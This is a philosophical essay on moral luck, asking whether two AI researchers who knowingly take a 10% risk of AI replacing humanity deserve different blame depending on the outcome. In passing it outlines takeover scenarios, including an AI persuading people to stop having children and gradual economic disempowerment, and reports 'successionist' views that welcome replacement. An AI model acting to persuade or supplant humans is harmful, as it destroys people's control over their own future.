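# Moral luck and blame for contributing to a risk that AI replaces humanity

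## Two researchers, the same risk and different results

Moral luck occurs when it is correct to judge a person for something that depends partly on factors outside that person's control. Bernard Williams introduced the term in 1976, and his exchange with Thomas Nagel made it a standing problem in ethics. Most examples in the literature are small in scale, such as a driver, a gunman or a bath left running. But the problem also arises for people who build AI systems that they or their colleagues think have a real chance of ending or replacing humanity.

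Two researchers in different possible worlds have the same training and motives, and they do identical work on identical projects. Both know, from the same evidence, that their project has a 10% chance of replacing humanity, and both go ahead. The replacement happens in one world but not in the other, where the product sells well and the researcher eventually retires comfortably.

The unlucky researcher thought, knew and did the same things as the lucky one. The only difference is how the system turned out, which neither could have discovered beforehand. Did they do the same wrong, and do they deserve the same blame?

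The 10% is a stipulation, though people close to the technology do give such figures. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people in San Francisco put the chance of human extinction at 10% or higher. The stipulated 10% is the probability that the evidence supports. The system's design may have been harmless or deadly from the start, just as a pedestrian may already be standing around the corner when a drunk driver sets off.

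### What replacement covers

Replacement of humanity means that AI systems take humanity's place in shaping the future. This could happen if the AI systems kill everyone, if humans die out, or if humans survive but lose all control.

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) uses the philosopher David Benatar's distinction between "killing-extinction", which is involuntary, and "dying-extinction", which is not. In one of Torres's scenarios, a superintelligent system persuades everyone that having children is wrong, and the species dies out over 120 years without any violence.

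Loss of control is harder to define, because people hand decisions to machines all the time without losing anything important. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent human disempowerment strictly. Humanity must lose both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and any realistic means of regaining it, though people might stay numerous and prosperous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a looser definition that includes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" but possible. Those cases would be terrible, but they fall short of replacement.

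No AI system needs to seize power for any of this to happen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts passively ceding control as one form of losing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how that could happen. Economies and states serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and consumers. If machines do the work better and more cheaply, competition pushes firms and governments to use them, and those who resist lose out to those who don't. People's votes and spending then have less and less effect. Kulveit and colleagues think this too could end in extinction, once humans can no longer get the resources they need to live.

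Some disasters fall outside the definition. If someone used an AI system to design a pandemic that killed everyone and left no working machines behind, humanity would be extinct, but nothing would have replaced it. In the two-researcher case, "humanity" means human beings, though some philosophers use the word to include our machine descendants. Nick Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Torres points out that on this definition an AI system could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction.

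### Whether anyone has a complaint

Some people would not regard replacement as bad. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a New York symposium for "AI successionists", who see AI as humanity's rightful heir. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said that it would be fine if no humans survived, since the human spirit would live on in systems trained on human text. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* carries a similar remark from Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, who sees nothing "sacred about human DNA". Jaron Lanier, another computer scientist, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, thinks that few people hold this belief but that they are in positions of great influence.

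More people seem willing to accept a loss of control, at least to a benevolent system. Teslo found this view, called "handover", common among people in San Francisco who want humanity to survive. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that AI leaders were in dispute over whether humans should willingly step aside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

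The possibility that a world run by machines could be better than ours doesn't settle what the researchers owe to the people alive now. Even if the successionists were right about the long run, billions of people would lose their lives, or their say in the future, through a gamble they never agreed to. Torres notes that nearly everyone who has written on the ethics of extinction, including most of those who would like humanity to end, thinks that killing everyone would be very bad. We can therefore assume that the people whom the two researchers expose to the risk have a serious complaint. This assumption is weakest if everyone freely chose to let humanity die out, and the example excludes that case.

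### Wrongdoing, blame, guilt and punishment

Wrongdoing is doing what one ought not to do. Blameworthiness, or culpability, is deserving blame, and it comes in degrees. A person can do wrong without deserving blame. If a colleague had faked the safety tests and shown the researchers a risk of one in a billion, going ahead might still have been wrong, given the real danger, but it would be hard to blame the researchers for it. The example therefore raises separate questions about wrongdoing and blame. Someone could hold that the unlucky researcher did something worse than the lucky one but is no more to blame.

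"More to blame" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes how the philosopher Michael Zimmerman separates the scope of responsibility (what someone is responsible for) from its degree (how blameworthy they are). Hardly anyone would deny that the unlucky researcher is responsible for a replacement and the lucky one is not. The dispute is about whether they are equally blameworthy.

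Some definitions of blameworthiness already decide whether the two researchers are equally to blame. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of responsibility for civilian harm in military teams that use AI, follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in holding that people are blameworthy if they were at fault and their actions caused the harm or were a significant factor in it. The lucky researcher caused no such harm, so by this definition they are not blameworthy. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern (2018) instead defines the degree of blameworthiness relative to the agent's own probabilities and the values the agent puts on the possible outcomes. Those are the same for both researchers, so this definition makes them equally blameworthy. Each definition may suit its original purpose, but neither is a neutral starting point here. Defining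 "blameworthy" simply as "deserving blame" leaves the question open.

How guilty someone feels is a separate matter from how much blame they deserve. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something a bystander would not, which Williams called agent-regret. The unlucky researcher, if still alive, would presumably feel far worse than the lucky one. That alone doesn't show that the unlucky researcher deserves more blame, since the lorry driver feels terrible and deserves none.

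The law might have good reasons to punish completed harms more heavily than failed attempts even if the culprits were equally blameworthy. One such reason might be that there are limits on how far the state should pry into people's plans.

### The Control Principle and the two drivers

The argument that the researchers deserve equal blame rests on the Control Principle, the claim that people can be morally assessed only for what depends on factors under their control. A corollary is that two people ought not to be morally assessed differently if the only differences between them are due to factors beyond their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the principle with an everyday example in which you start to blame a woman for stepping on your toes, but stop when you learn that someone pushed her.

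Ordinary judgments of other cases seem to violate the principle. In *Moral Luck*, Nagel imagines a drunk driver whose car swerves on to the sidewalk. If the sidewalk is empty, the driver has committed a fairly minor offence, and others will reproach the driver mildly. If there are pedestrians in the way, the driver is to blame for their deaths and will probably be charged with manslaughter. The drinking and the swerve are the same in both cases, and the driver has no control over who is walking there. Luck in how one's actions turn out is called resultant luck.

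Nagel tells a similar story about a driver who hasn't had the brakes checked recently. That driver is negligent, because they take a risk that a careful person would have noticed. Recklessness is knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The two researchers knew about the 10% risk, so they were reckless if taking it was unjustified. If it was justified, they are more like Williams's lorry driver, whom Nagel also discusses and who has nothing to reproach himself for even though a child is dead. In Nagel's driving examples, a bad result adds to the blame only if the driver was already at fault. He treats large political gambles differently. He thinks that if the British had crushed the American Revolution and ruled more harshly afterwards, the attempt would have been no less noble, but its leaders would have had to reproach themselves for what other colonists suffered as a result.

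Another kind of luck is circumstantial luck, which is luck in the situations a person faces. Someone who would gladly have joined the project but was never offered a job was lucky in their circumstances. Constitutive luck is luck in the kind of person one is, such as being cautious or ambitious by temperament. The two researchers in the example have the same circumstantial and constitutive luck, so they differ only in resultant luck.

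The corollary implies that the two researchers deserve the same assessment, but it doesn't settle how harsh that assessment should be. Both ways of making them equal are uncomfortable. We could level down, blaming the unlucky researcher only for taking a risk and adding no blame for the end of human control over the future. Or we could level up. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) does this for the drivers, arguing that a certain kind of reckless driving is as bad as manslaughter even when the road turns out to be empty. By the same reasoning, the lucky researcher is as blameworthy as someone who helped to bring about humanity's replacement. People who find both conclusions incredible have a motive to reject the Control Principle, at least for results, but they then have to explain how something the researchers couldn't influence makes one of them more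 culpable.

### How the researchers differ from the drivers

Drunk driving is common enough that a court can use statistics to tell roughly how dangerous it is. Replacement would happen at most once, so there are no frequencies to consult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control "varies greatly", and Sienicki and Sienicki decline to put a number on extinction. The result would also do little to check an estimate. Humanity would probably survive whether the chance of replacement was 10% or one in a million, so people in the lucky researcher's world will be tempted to conclude that there was never much danger.

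The researchers also share the danger. A person building AI at one of the big labs told Teslo that their greatest fear was that "we might all die", which includes their own death. This makes it harder to see the researchers as callously gambling only with other people's lives, and may even be some evidence that they think the risk is worth taking. But sharing a risk with people doesn't mean having their permission to impose it. A drunk driver also endangers himself, and pedestrians can still object to the danger he puts them in.

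Nagel's driver acts alone, whereas a large AI project has many contributors. If a thousand people work on it and the 10% risk is divided evenly, each person's share is a 0.01% chance of replacing humanity. That sounds negligible, but if replacement meant the death of eight billion people, each share would amount to 800,000 expected deaths. Dividing the risk evenly is only one way to count, though. If one researcher resigned and the company hired another, the risk might not change at all, and a few people's decisions might account for most of it. Sienicki and Sienicki list "fragmented responsibility" among the ways an organization can reach a catastrophe, and in the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, there may be no single decision to point to. *Bad, mad, and cooked* holds that any judgment of an individual's blame has to consider the institution in which they acted. That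 might reduce a junior engineer's blame, but it does much less to excuse the people who set the institution's direction.

The last difference is who would be left to judge. After a fatal crash, police, relatives and newspapers can blame the driver. If AI systems killed everyone, no human would be left to blame the unlucky researcher, and the researcher would not be alive to feel guilty. If humans survived but lost control, billions of people could still blame those responsible, though they might have no power to do anything about it.

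## Arguments over whether results change how much blame is deserved

Philosophers who accept resultant moral luck believe that an observer who could see into both researchers' worlds, and knew exactly what each thought and did, should blame the unlucky researcher more. Those who reject it believe that the two deserve equal blame. Nagel, whose driver examples dominate the modern debate, thought that neither side could fully win.

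### Nagel's paradox

Nagel doesn't think cases like the two drivers are enough to refute the Control Principle, because he sees it as more than a generalization from a few easy cases of accident or ignorance. Each time we notice a new way in which a result was outside someone's control, we feel some pressure to stop blaming them for it. He compares this with scepticism about knowledge, where applying ordinary standards of evidence consistently seems to leave us knowing nothing.

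Luck affects choices as well as results. Suppose we ignore how the two projects turned out and blame both researchers only for choosing to go ahead. They made that choice partly because they were ambitious, and because they happened to be alive when such systems became possible and someone offered them a job. They controlled little of this. Nagel thinks that if we subtract everything they didn't control, what remains to judge shrinks to "an extensionless point". The reason for blaming the two researchers equally would then also be a reason to blame nobody for anything.

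Nagel suggests that when we ordinarily judge negligence and failed attempts, we roughly multiply the person's mental fault by the seriousness of the outcome. Taken literally, this could have the strange result that an engineer who merely forgot to repeat one safety test is more culpable than a murderer, because hardly any outcome is more serious than AI replacing humanity. The product is also zero if nothing bad happens, yet Nagel clearly thinks that a drunk driver who hits nobody deserves some reproach. Anyone who thinks results affect blame probably needs a rule under which people deserve some blame for the fault itself and more if the outcome is bad.

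Nagel thinks these harsher judgments are more than moods brought on by a disaster, because people can state them in advance. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while hurrying back to check, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if it hasn't. The researchers could make the same kind of conditional judgment the day before launch.

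Rudy Hiller (2016), in *How to (dis)solve Nagel's paradox about moral luck and responsibility*, replies that the paradox arises only if responsibility requires total control, and defends a less demanding account of control as fair opportunity. Both researchers seem to have had a fair opportunity, since they knew the risk and could have resigned. If so, we could hold them responsible without first asking where their ambition came from. The account does not settle whether the result should add to their blame.

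### What guilt and resentment show

The legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks results should change how much blame a person deserves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that we resent people who cause harm more than people who try and fail, and that we feel guiltier when we have caused harm ourselves. Even while we are deciding what to do, the consequences seem to matter to the moral quality of the choice. Moore thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. If humans lost control to AI but survived, they would presumably resent the unlucky researcher bitterly, and Moore would count this as evidence of what that researcher deserves.

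Moore also suspects that we confuse the Control Principle with a more sensible idea about freak events. If a hurricane-force wind blows an assassin's bullet off course, that is luck in the everyday sense. But if the bullet flies normally and hits, the assassin can't plead bad luck by saying that he didn't control the weather. By this standard, it is doubtful that the "unlucky" researcher had bad luck, because a one-in-ten result is not freakish and the researcher knew beforehand that it could happen.

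Opponents accept that we have these reactions but explain them differently. We might be copying the law, which punishes completed crimes more severely than attempts, or assuming that people whose actions end badly had worse attitudes, a tendency for which psychologists have some evidence. It could also be appropriate to *feel* differently about the two researchers without judging their conduct differently. Moore replies that once we admit the unlucky researcher should feel guiltier, we have no good reason to deny that they are guiltier.

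This rejoinder is somewhat persuasive about guilt, but less so about resentment. Survivors of a replacement would be grieving and terrified, so it would be hard to tell how much of their anger reflected a judgment about how much blame someone deserved. They might well hate even a researcher who had taken every reasonable precaution.

### The lorry driver and Gauguin

Williams's faultless lorry driver shows why we should not infer blame too quickly from feelings. Agent-regret centres on the thought that it would have been much better if *I* had acted otherwise, and it can make a person want to compensate the victim. Williams observes that people will rightly try to console the driver, but would have doubts about a driver who accepted the consolation too readily. The philosopher Susan Wolf describes a "nameless virtue" of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, even beyond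 what justice requires. A researcher whose work contributed to AI replacing humanity would lack this virtue if they pointed out that the odds had been nine to one in humanity's favour and then felt fine.

Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, offers a less mysterious account of the driver's feelings. A decent driver knows that people make mistakes and that he has an interest in finding himself innocent, so he can't be completely confident that he wasn't negligent. Friends who tell him it wasn't his fault give him evidence that he can trust his own judgment. The unlucky researcher would have even more reason for self-doubt, since pay and reputation may have made the risk look more acceptable than it was. Rosebury would sympathize with any misery that remained after all such doubts had gone, but wouldn't call it moral.

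Williams's other main case is a simplified version of the painter Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art in Tahiti without knowing whether he will succeed. Williams suggests that success might partly shield Gauguin from the usual moral assessment, because he has a basis for thinking his choice was justified only if he paints great pictures. *Gauguin's lucky escape* (Lang, 2018) stresses that this is a different issue from the degrees of blame in Nagel's examples.

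It also matters whether a failure is intrinsic or extrinsic to the project. If Gauguin had drowned on the way to Tahiti, his failure would have been extrinsic. He would have lacked a justification, but nothing would have shown that he was wrong. If he had arrived and turned out to have no talent, the failure would have been intrinsic, and he would have been positively unjustified. An AI project would fail extrinsically if the company went bankrupt, and intrinsically if its system took over the world, because the researchers had staked everything on being able to build a system that wouldn't.

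The lucky researcher might therefore say, as Gauguin could, that things worked out and that this gives some reason to think the gamble was right. But Williams doesn't think Gauguin's success obliges his family to stop complaining. The people the researcher endangered could also keep their complaint, however much they enjoyed the product. In a later postscript, Williams accepted that immunity to luck is built into morality as we usually understand it. He concluded that morality matters less than we thought, and that we should care about the broader question of how to live.

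Rosebury would judge Gauguin entirely on what he did before leaving, including whether he asked if he could become a great painter at home and if guilt about his family would spoil his work. If he considered such questions as carefully as he could and still judged it right to go, he is not to blame, even if his family dies in misery. If he did not think carefully, great paintings would not excuse him, because they are only "gambler's luck". Rosebury adds that the duty to inquire becomes stricter as the stakes rise. With all of humanity at stake, it is hard to think of a stricter duty than the researchers'. They would have to ask whether a slower project could bring most of the same benefits more safely, and whether the claim that someone else would build the system anyway was true or just convenient.

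### Taking credit for success

In a 1988 article on responsibility and luck, the legal philosopher Tony Honoré compared acting to placing a bet, since we can't know how our actions will turn out. He argued that because we claim the credit when they turn out well, consistency requires us to accept the discredit when they don't. He thought this was fair to anyone with a reasonable ability to choose well, because over a lifetime such a person will win more than they lose.

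Many AI researchers hope that their work will cure diseases and make people richer, and they would expect some thanks if it did. Those benefits also depend on things they don't control, such as whether the biology turns out to be tractable. A researcher who plans to take credit if the project cures cancer therefore can't consistently plan to plead bad luck if it replaces humanity.

The researcher could avoid the inconsistency by giving up credit for good results. Someone who denies moral luck can hold that people deserve praise for careful, well-meant work whether or not it cures anything, and blame for reckless work whether or not it kills anyone. Few people in any profession follow this rule, but their failure to follow it doesn't make it wrong. Honoré's claim about fairness also fits the AI case badly. His bettor places many small bets, and the wins can make up for the losses. Later successes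 could not make up for the replacement of humanity, and most of the people who would bear that loss did not place the bet. Honoré also distinguished responsibility for outcomes from blame, so his argument may show only that the unlucky researcher is responsible for the result.

The philosopher Michael Otsuka uses a similar idea to reach a conclusion about blame itself. He borrows a distinction from debates about equality between option luck, which is the outcome of a gamble we could have declined, and brute luck, which is all other luck. A careful driver who hits a dog suffers brute luck and isn't blameworthy. A reckless driver could have avoided all blame by driving properly, so they are more blameworthy if the dog dies than if it escapes. On this view, the unlucky researcher can't complain about extra blame, because they could have been sure of avoiding blame by working on something else.

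That answers the objection that the extra blame has no basis. But the lucky researcher passed up the same chance, and a skeptic will ask why only the unlucky one deserves extra blame.

### Intentions, scope and degree

Two centuries before Nagel, Adam Smith wrote that all praise and blame must ultimately belong to the "intention or affection of the heart". He also admitted that hardly anyone judges this way in practice, because an action's actual consequences strongly affect how we feel about it, even when we accept the rule in the abstract. Neither of our researchers intended any harm, so Smith's rule needs some stretching to cover them. Both were willing to expose everyone to a danger they knew about, and if that willingness counts as an affection of the heart, they deserve equal blame under the rule. Joel Feinberg replies that luck affects the inner world too, since a coughing fit can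 interrupt a decision just as a bird can get in the way of a bullet.

Zimmerman distinguishes the scope of responsibility from its degree, so the view is compatible with saying that the unlucky researcher is to blame *for* the replacement. In his example, George shoots at Henry and kills him, while Georg shoots at Henrik and misses. Only George has a death within the scope of his responsibility, but Zimmerman thinks both men deserve the same amount of blame.

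Tiffany (2023), in *Inclusive Blameworthiness and the Wrongfulness of Causing Harm*, replies that we can't separate scope from degree so neatly, because the amount of blame depends partly on what it is for. Tiffany adopts a formula from earlier writers on punishment:

deserved blame ∝ W × R

Here W is how wrong the action was, and R is how responsible the person was for it, from 0 (fully excused) to 1 (fully responsible). A murderer deserves more blame than a petty thief even if both had complete control over what they did, because W is larger for murder. Tiffany thinks that causing harm can make an action more wrong, in which case W is larger for the unlucky researcher although R is the same for both. If pressure from competitors halved R for each of them, it would halve the blame each deserved and leave the ratio between them unchanged. Unlike Nagel's product, the formula doesn't reduce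 the lucky researcher's blame to zero, since exposing people to the danger can be seriously wrong by itself.

The formula helps locate the disagreement but doesn't settle it. Zimmerman could accept that blame depends on W and R and still insist that the two researchers committed the same wrong, that of taking an unjustified risk. Tiffany concedes that some of the old worries about luck will return as worries about wrongfulness, but denies that considerations about control must apply to wrongfulness in the same way.

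### Results as evidence of carelessness

Another explanation for our harsher judgments is that results are evidence of people's states of mind. Norvin Richards argues that we rarely know how committed a would-be murderer was, and that success is some evidence of a serious plan. We therefore have grounds for treating the successful murderer more harshly even if, unknown to us, the failed one was just as determined. Rosebury similarly argues that in cases of negligence, what looks like bad luck may sometimes result from slightly greater carelessness that no one noticed.

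The same would be true of real AI projects. Suppose that half of them are careful and carry a 5% risk of replacing humanity, and the other half are careless and carry a 15% risk. If a project picked at random replaced humanity, that would be good evidence of carelessness, because the probability that the project was careless would rise from 50% to 75%. If humanity survived, that would be almost no evidence of care, because the probability would fall only to about 47%.

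None of this applies to our two researchers, because we stipulated that they were equally careful. If the unlucky one still seems more blameworthy, defenders of the argument can say that our intuitions don't fully reflect this stipulation, since in real life we never know that two people were equally careful.

The parent running up the stairs is a harder case for them. The parent already knows how careless they were and yet, if Nagel is right, also knows that the seriousness of what they have done depends on whether the baby has drowned. Rosebury answers that a parent who finds the baby drowned feels both horror and self-reproach and can't easily tell them apart. He describes the unlucky parent's case as negligence multiplied by disaster and the lucky parent's as negligence multiplied by "nothing much". He thinks the lucky parent deserves equal self-reproach, and that the cold sweat the memory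 can bring on years later suggests such parents half know it. He seems right about the cold sweat, but someone who already believes in moral luck can agree that lucky parents should reproach themselves and add that unlucky ones should do so more.

### The basketball coach

David Enoch compares moral assessment to judging a basketball coach who has to choose who will take the last shot in a tied game. Picking her best shooter is a good decision even if the shot misses, and picking her worst is a bad one even if it goes in. We seem to have no trouble assessing how well she chose given her situation, so Enoch sees no reason why moral assessment couldn't work the same way. On this view, the two researchers deserve the same assessment because they made the same choices in the same situation.

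Enoch also suggests that such assessments help us predict how people will behave, and that the quality of a decision is usually a better guide to this than its outcome. This matters for the lucky researcher, who may be hiring for another project. Someone who takes seven independent risks, each with a 10% chance that AI replaces humanity, has less than an even chance of avoiding that outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes some ways to resist Enoch's argument. People often do predict from past results, whether or not they should, and the philosopher Mitchell Berman has proposed an account of what blame is for that gives results a role. Williams would deny even the claim about rationality, since he thinks the outcome of Gauguin's choice can rationally justify it. The coach's case also differs from the researchers' because a missed shot wrongs nobody. If blame is partly meant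 to answer to the people someone has injured, assessing only decisions could leave something out. Enoch's example shows that assessment without luck is possible and that we often care about it, but showing that blame has to work that way would take a further argument.

### Two assassins and a thousand researchers

The most recent argument on this side is especially relevant to large projects. *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes* (Talbert 2024) starts from two cases devised by the philosopher Sara Bernstein. In the first, two assassins shoot a man called Victim at the same time, and either shot alone would have killed him. In the second, two assassins shoot Hardy Victim, who is so tough that it takes both shots to kill him. Bernstein thinks people are responsible for an outcome in proportion to how much they contributed to causing it, so comparing the assassins' responsibility requires working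 out which pair contributed more.

Whose assassins contributed more depends on what causation is. According to one kind of theory, causes produce their effects by transferring something like energy. Each of Victim's assassins supplied enough to kill him, while each of Hardy Victim's supplied only part of what was needed, so on that view Victim's assassins contributed more. According to another kind, a cause is something without which the effect wouldn't have happened. Hardy Victim would have survived if either of his assassins hadn't acted, while Victim would have died even if one of his hadn't, so on this view Hardy Victim's assassins contributed more.

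Talbert thinks it would be absurd if blame depended on which theory of causation is correct. Suppose we know everything about the assassins' motives and intentions, and a philosopher then persuades us to switch to a different theory of causation. We won't think we have learned anything about how much resentment the assassins deserve. A person's causal contribution may affect what they are responsible for, but if it doesn't affect how blameworthy they are, then neither does the outcome, because an outcome could hardly count against someone except through their connection to it.

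Adding more people makes the oddity worse. Bernstein imagines 100 assassins who each press a button that would have killed Victim on its own, and she thinks each is less responsible because there are so many of them. Carolina Sartorio also finds reduced responsibility in the opposite kind of case, where an explosion requires every one of 1,000 people to press a button. She thinks each person is much less responsible than a lone bomber would be.

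A large AI company could resemble either case. If it could replace any engineer within a week, or if a rival would soon have built the same system, the staff are like Victim's assassins, since no single person's work changes the outcome. If the system needed every component they built, they are like Hardy Victim's assassins. Someone who ties blame to causal contribution has to decide which description is correct, and then which theory of causation is true, before saying how much blame a given engineer deserves. They may also have to accept that the company could reduce everyone's blame by hiring another thousand people. Talbert's view avoids these problems because it bases each employee's blameworthiness on how much regard for other people their motives and intentions showed, which doesn't change when the company hires more people.

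People at the company can still deserve different amounts of blame. An executive who dismissed the 10% figure showed less regard for others than an engineer who joined to reduce the risk. Beliefs about causation can also matter. Someone who believes that their resignation would change nothing may show less disregard by staying than someone who knows that the project would collapse without them. The actual causal facts don't affect blame if nobody could have known them.

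The same goes for disasters that happen in unexpected ways. Bernstein describes an assassin who misses, but whose shot wakes a cassowary that mauls the victim to death. Many people feel that the assassin isn't fully responsible for such an odd death, but Talbert doesn't think the bird makes the assassin any less blameworthy. By the same reasoning, if the researchers had feared a sudden takeover but their system replaced humanity through slow economic change, they would be no less to blame.

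Talbert's critics object that he leaves out what people care about most. Bernstein describes an officer who has one bullet left and could save any one of four soldiers, but can't bring herself to choose, so all four die. Bernstein thinks that an account of the officer's blameworthiness that ignores the deaths misses most of what matters to the families. Talbert replies that the deaths explain why the families blame the officer and what their blame feels like, but that whether she deserves it depends on why she froze. He thinks a compulsive disorder, for example, would make a great difference.

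In a later book that Talbert discusses, Lang goes further and argues that results can make intentions themselves worse. Two people each press a button at random, knowing that it will injure someone. One breaks a stranger's arm and the other kills ten people. In Lang's view, the second person's state of mind was worse because of what it led to. Talbert agrees that it was more regrettable, but he can't see how the ten deaths could show that the second person had less regard for others when pressing the button.

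Another possible reply is that Talbert's cases are unusually difficult. Any plausible theory of causation implies that the drunk driver killed the pedestrian, and a puzzle about a thousand engineers needn't make that death irrelevant to how much blame the driver deserves. This reply would preserve moral luck in the driver's case, but would make it least useful for AI projects, where there may be no simple answer to who caused what.

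### People whom the lab never hired

Those who accept moral luck also argue that if luck in results can't affect blame, luck in circumstances shouldn't either. Suppose two people were equally eager to join the lucky researcher's team. One accepted an offer, but her visa application failed. The other would have applied if a recruiter had called, but none did, and he became a schoolteacher. If luck can't affect how much blame people deserve, both seem to deserve as much as the people who spent years building the system.

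Zimmerman accepts such conclusions. He thinks that people can be blameworthy for what they would freely have done, even if there is nothing that they are responsible *for*. In *Accepting Moral Luck*, Hartman tries to show how odd that would be with the example of Charles, who would gamble away his family's savings at a casino if he lost his job. His wife learns this from an angel and blames him. Charles would find her blame unintelligible, since he has never gambled recklessly or planned to, and he disapproves of it. The schoolteacher would be just as bewildered if someone blamed him for helping to endanger humanity.

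Hartman writes in *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality* that most philosophers in the debate take a middle position, allowing that luck in circumstances and character can affect blame but denying that luck in results can. Hartman argues by analogy that this position is unstable. Three assassins set out to kill. Sneezy has a sneezing fit and can't pull the trigger, Off-Target fires but a bird gets in the way, and Bullseye fires and kills. If luck can make Off-Target more blameworthy than Sneezy, whose plans were the same until the last moment, it would be strange if luck couldn't also make Bullseye more blameworthy than Off-Target.

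He thinks that fairness doesn't favour the middle position either. The replacement depended on the unlucky researcher's free choice, and the researcher had a fair opportunity to avoid it. Results are even a fairer basis for blame than temptations in one respect, because people don't choose which temptations they face but can avoid the danger of a terrible result by not taking the risk. These are good answers to the charge that extra blame would be unfair. But free choice and a fair opportunity to avoid the result are only necessary conditions for deserving extra blame, so meeting them doesn't show that the unlucky researcher deserves it.

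Defenders of the middle position reply to the analogy in several ways. Eduardo Rivera-López argues that we should accept only as much moral luck as we need to hold people responsible at all, and that we don't need to accept luck in results. Others deny that Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target. Circumstances do clearly seem to matter in some cases, such as Nagel's example of a quiet businessman in Argentina who would have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed in Germany, but these cases are much less like the difference between a hit and a miss.

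Talbert's approach may be the best solution. If blame depends on people's actual motives and intentions, the schoolteacher deserves none, because he never intended to take part. The woman whose visa application failed did intend to. If she knew about the 10% risk and accepted the job anyway, she had already shown much of the same disregard as her would-be colleagues, though they repeated the choice every working day. Some people will still find this too hard on her, but it is far less absurd than blaming the teacher. Luck still plays a part, since the teacher might have formed the same intention if he had received the phone call, but the approach gives a reason to draw the line for blame somewhere before the results are known.

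Hartman, following John Greco, thinks equal blame seems attractive because we confuse how good or bad people are with how good or bad their records are. The two researchers are equally bad people, if they are bad at all, but only one has the replacement of humanity on their record. Talbert responds by asking why a worse record should make more resentment appropriate if it reveals no further disregard for anyone. Hartman's distinction alone doesn't seem to explain why.

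### What the lucky researcher deserves

If exposing everyone to the 10% risk was unjustified, most people who accept moral luck still blame the lucky researcher, but less than the unlucky one. Otsuka's reckless driver remains blameworthy when the dog escapes, and so does Hartman's assassin whose bullet hits a bird. It is hard to say how much less blame the lucky researcher deserves. Tiffany warns against using the formula for blame to calculate exact quantities, and thinks broad categories may sometimes be more suitable than a scale.

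Nagel's remarks about political gambles suggest that success might do more than that for the lucky researcher. He thinks the Decembrists, the officers who rose against the Russian tsar in 1825, would have been heroes if they had won. An AI company that took a terrible risk and then cured cancer might hope to be judged the same way. But Nagel also says that some things are so risky that no results can make them all right, and taking a one-in-ten chance of replacing humanity is a strong candidate. His remarks about Neville Chamberlain may be a better guide. If Hitler had died of a heart attack soon after the Munich agreement, Chamberlain would have escaped responsibility for a catastrophe, but he would still have betrayed the Czechs.

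Zimmerman, Rosebury, Enoch and Talbert argue that the lucky researcher deserves exactly as much blame as the unlucky one, though they don't expect the two to receive the same amount. Talbert points out that when no one has died, people have no grief to sharpen their anger and little to draw their attention to what someone was willing to do, so lucky people often get less blame than they deserve. A researcher who risked humanity's future, happened to cause no harm, and retired comfortably could be an extreme example.

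## Judging a technology afterwards when the worst result may leave no judges

Some philosophers of technology have used moral luck to argue that we can judge dangerous inventions only in retrospect. That view should appeal to anyone who thinks an unlucky researcher deserves more blame than a lucky one. But if AI systems kill everyone, nobody will be left to judge the invention.

### The urn and the driver

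*Living with Uncertainty* (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2004) is about nanotechnology, but its argument applies to any technology that starts processes its makers can't control. It begins with a bet. Two thirds of the balls in an urn are black and one third are white, and you have to guess the colour of a ball drawn at random. You should always guess black, even though you will be wrong about a third of the time. If a white ball comes out, you have lost, but guessing black was still rational, and nothing you learn after the draw can change that.

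Dupuy and Grinbaum then describe a drunk driver much like Nagel's. He brakes too late at a red light and skids to a halt just past the pedestrian crossing. Either the crossing is empty or he kills a child. They hold that the law and morality will judge him differently depending on which happens. They add that even if he had been sober and had nothing to reproach himself for, the result would affect how he and others judged his conduct.

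They conclude that we can't judge a moral choice the way we judge a bet. Humanity as a whole has chosen to develop its powers, much as the man chose to drive. No one can tell whether the choice will lead to irreversible catastrophe or people will find a way to avert it. "Judgement can only be retrospective," they write, and all we can know beforehand is that it will depend on things we haven't yet learned. They also don't think we could work out the odds and treat the choice as a bet, because each possible catastrophe is a singular event and the people predicting it are part of the system they are trying to predict.

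This conclusion is stronger than the driver example supports. We can condemn a drunk man for driving without knowing who was on the crossing. If the result matters, it adds to a judgment we could already have made when he started the car. *Living with uncertainty* (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2005), which makes a version of the argument about climate change, uses Gauguin instead of the driver. He is a better example for the argument because Williams thought that only success could justify Gauguin's choice to leave. Even so, Gauguin's wife could reasonably have complained on the day he left.

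The urn case also differs from the drunk driver's in more than one way, since nobody gets hurt when a white ball comes out and the person guessing did nothing wrong. Suppose a kidnapper forces you to bet on the urn and will kill a stranger if you lose. You guess black, the ball is white, and the stranger dies. You would probably feel dreadful, but few people would blame you or say you should have guessed white. So the result doesn't start to affect blame just because someone's life depends on it. Unlike you, the drunk driver was at fault before he reached the crossing. The sober driver is more like you, and agent-regret seems enough to explain why he would feel so bad.

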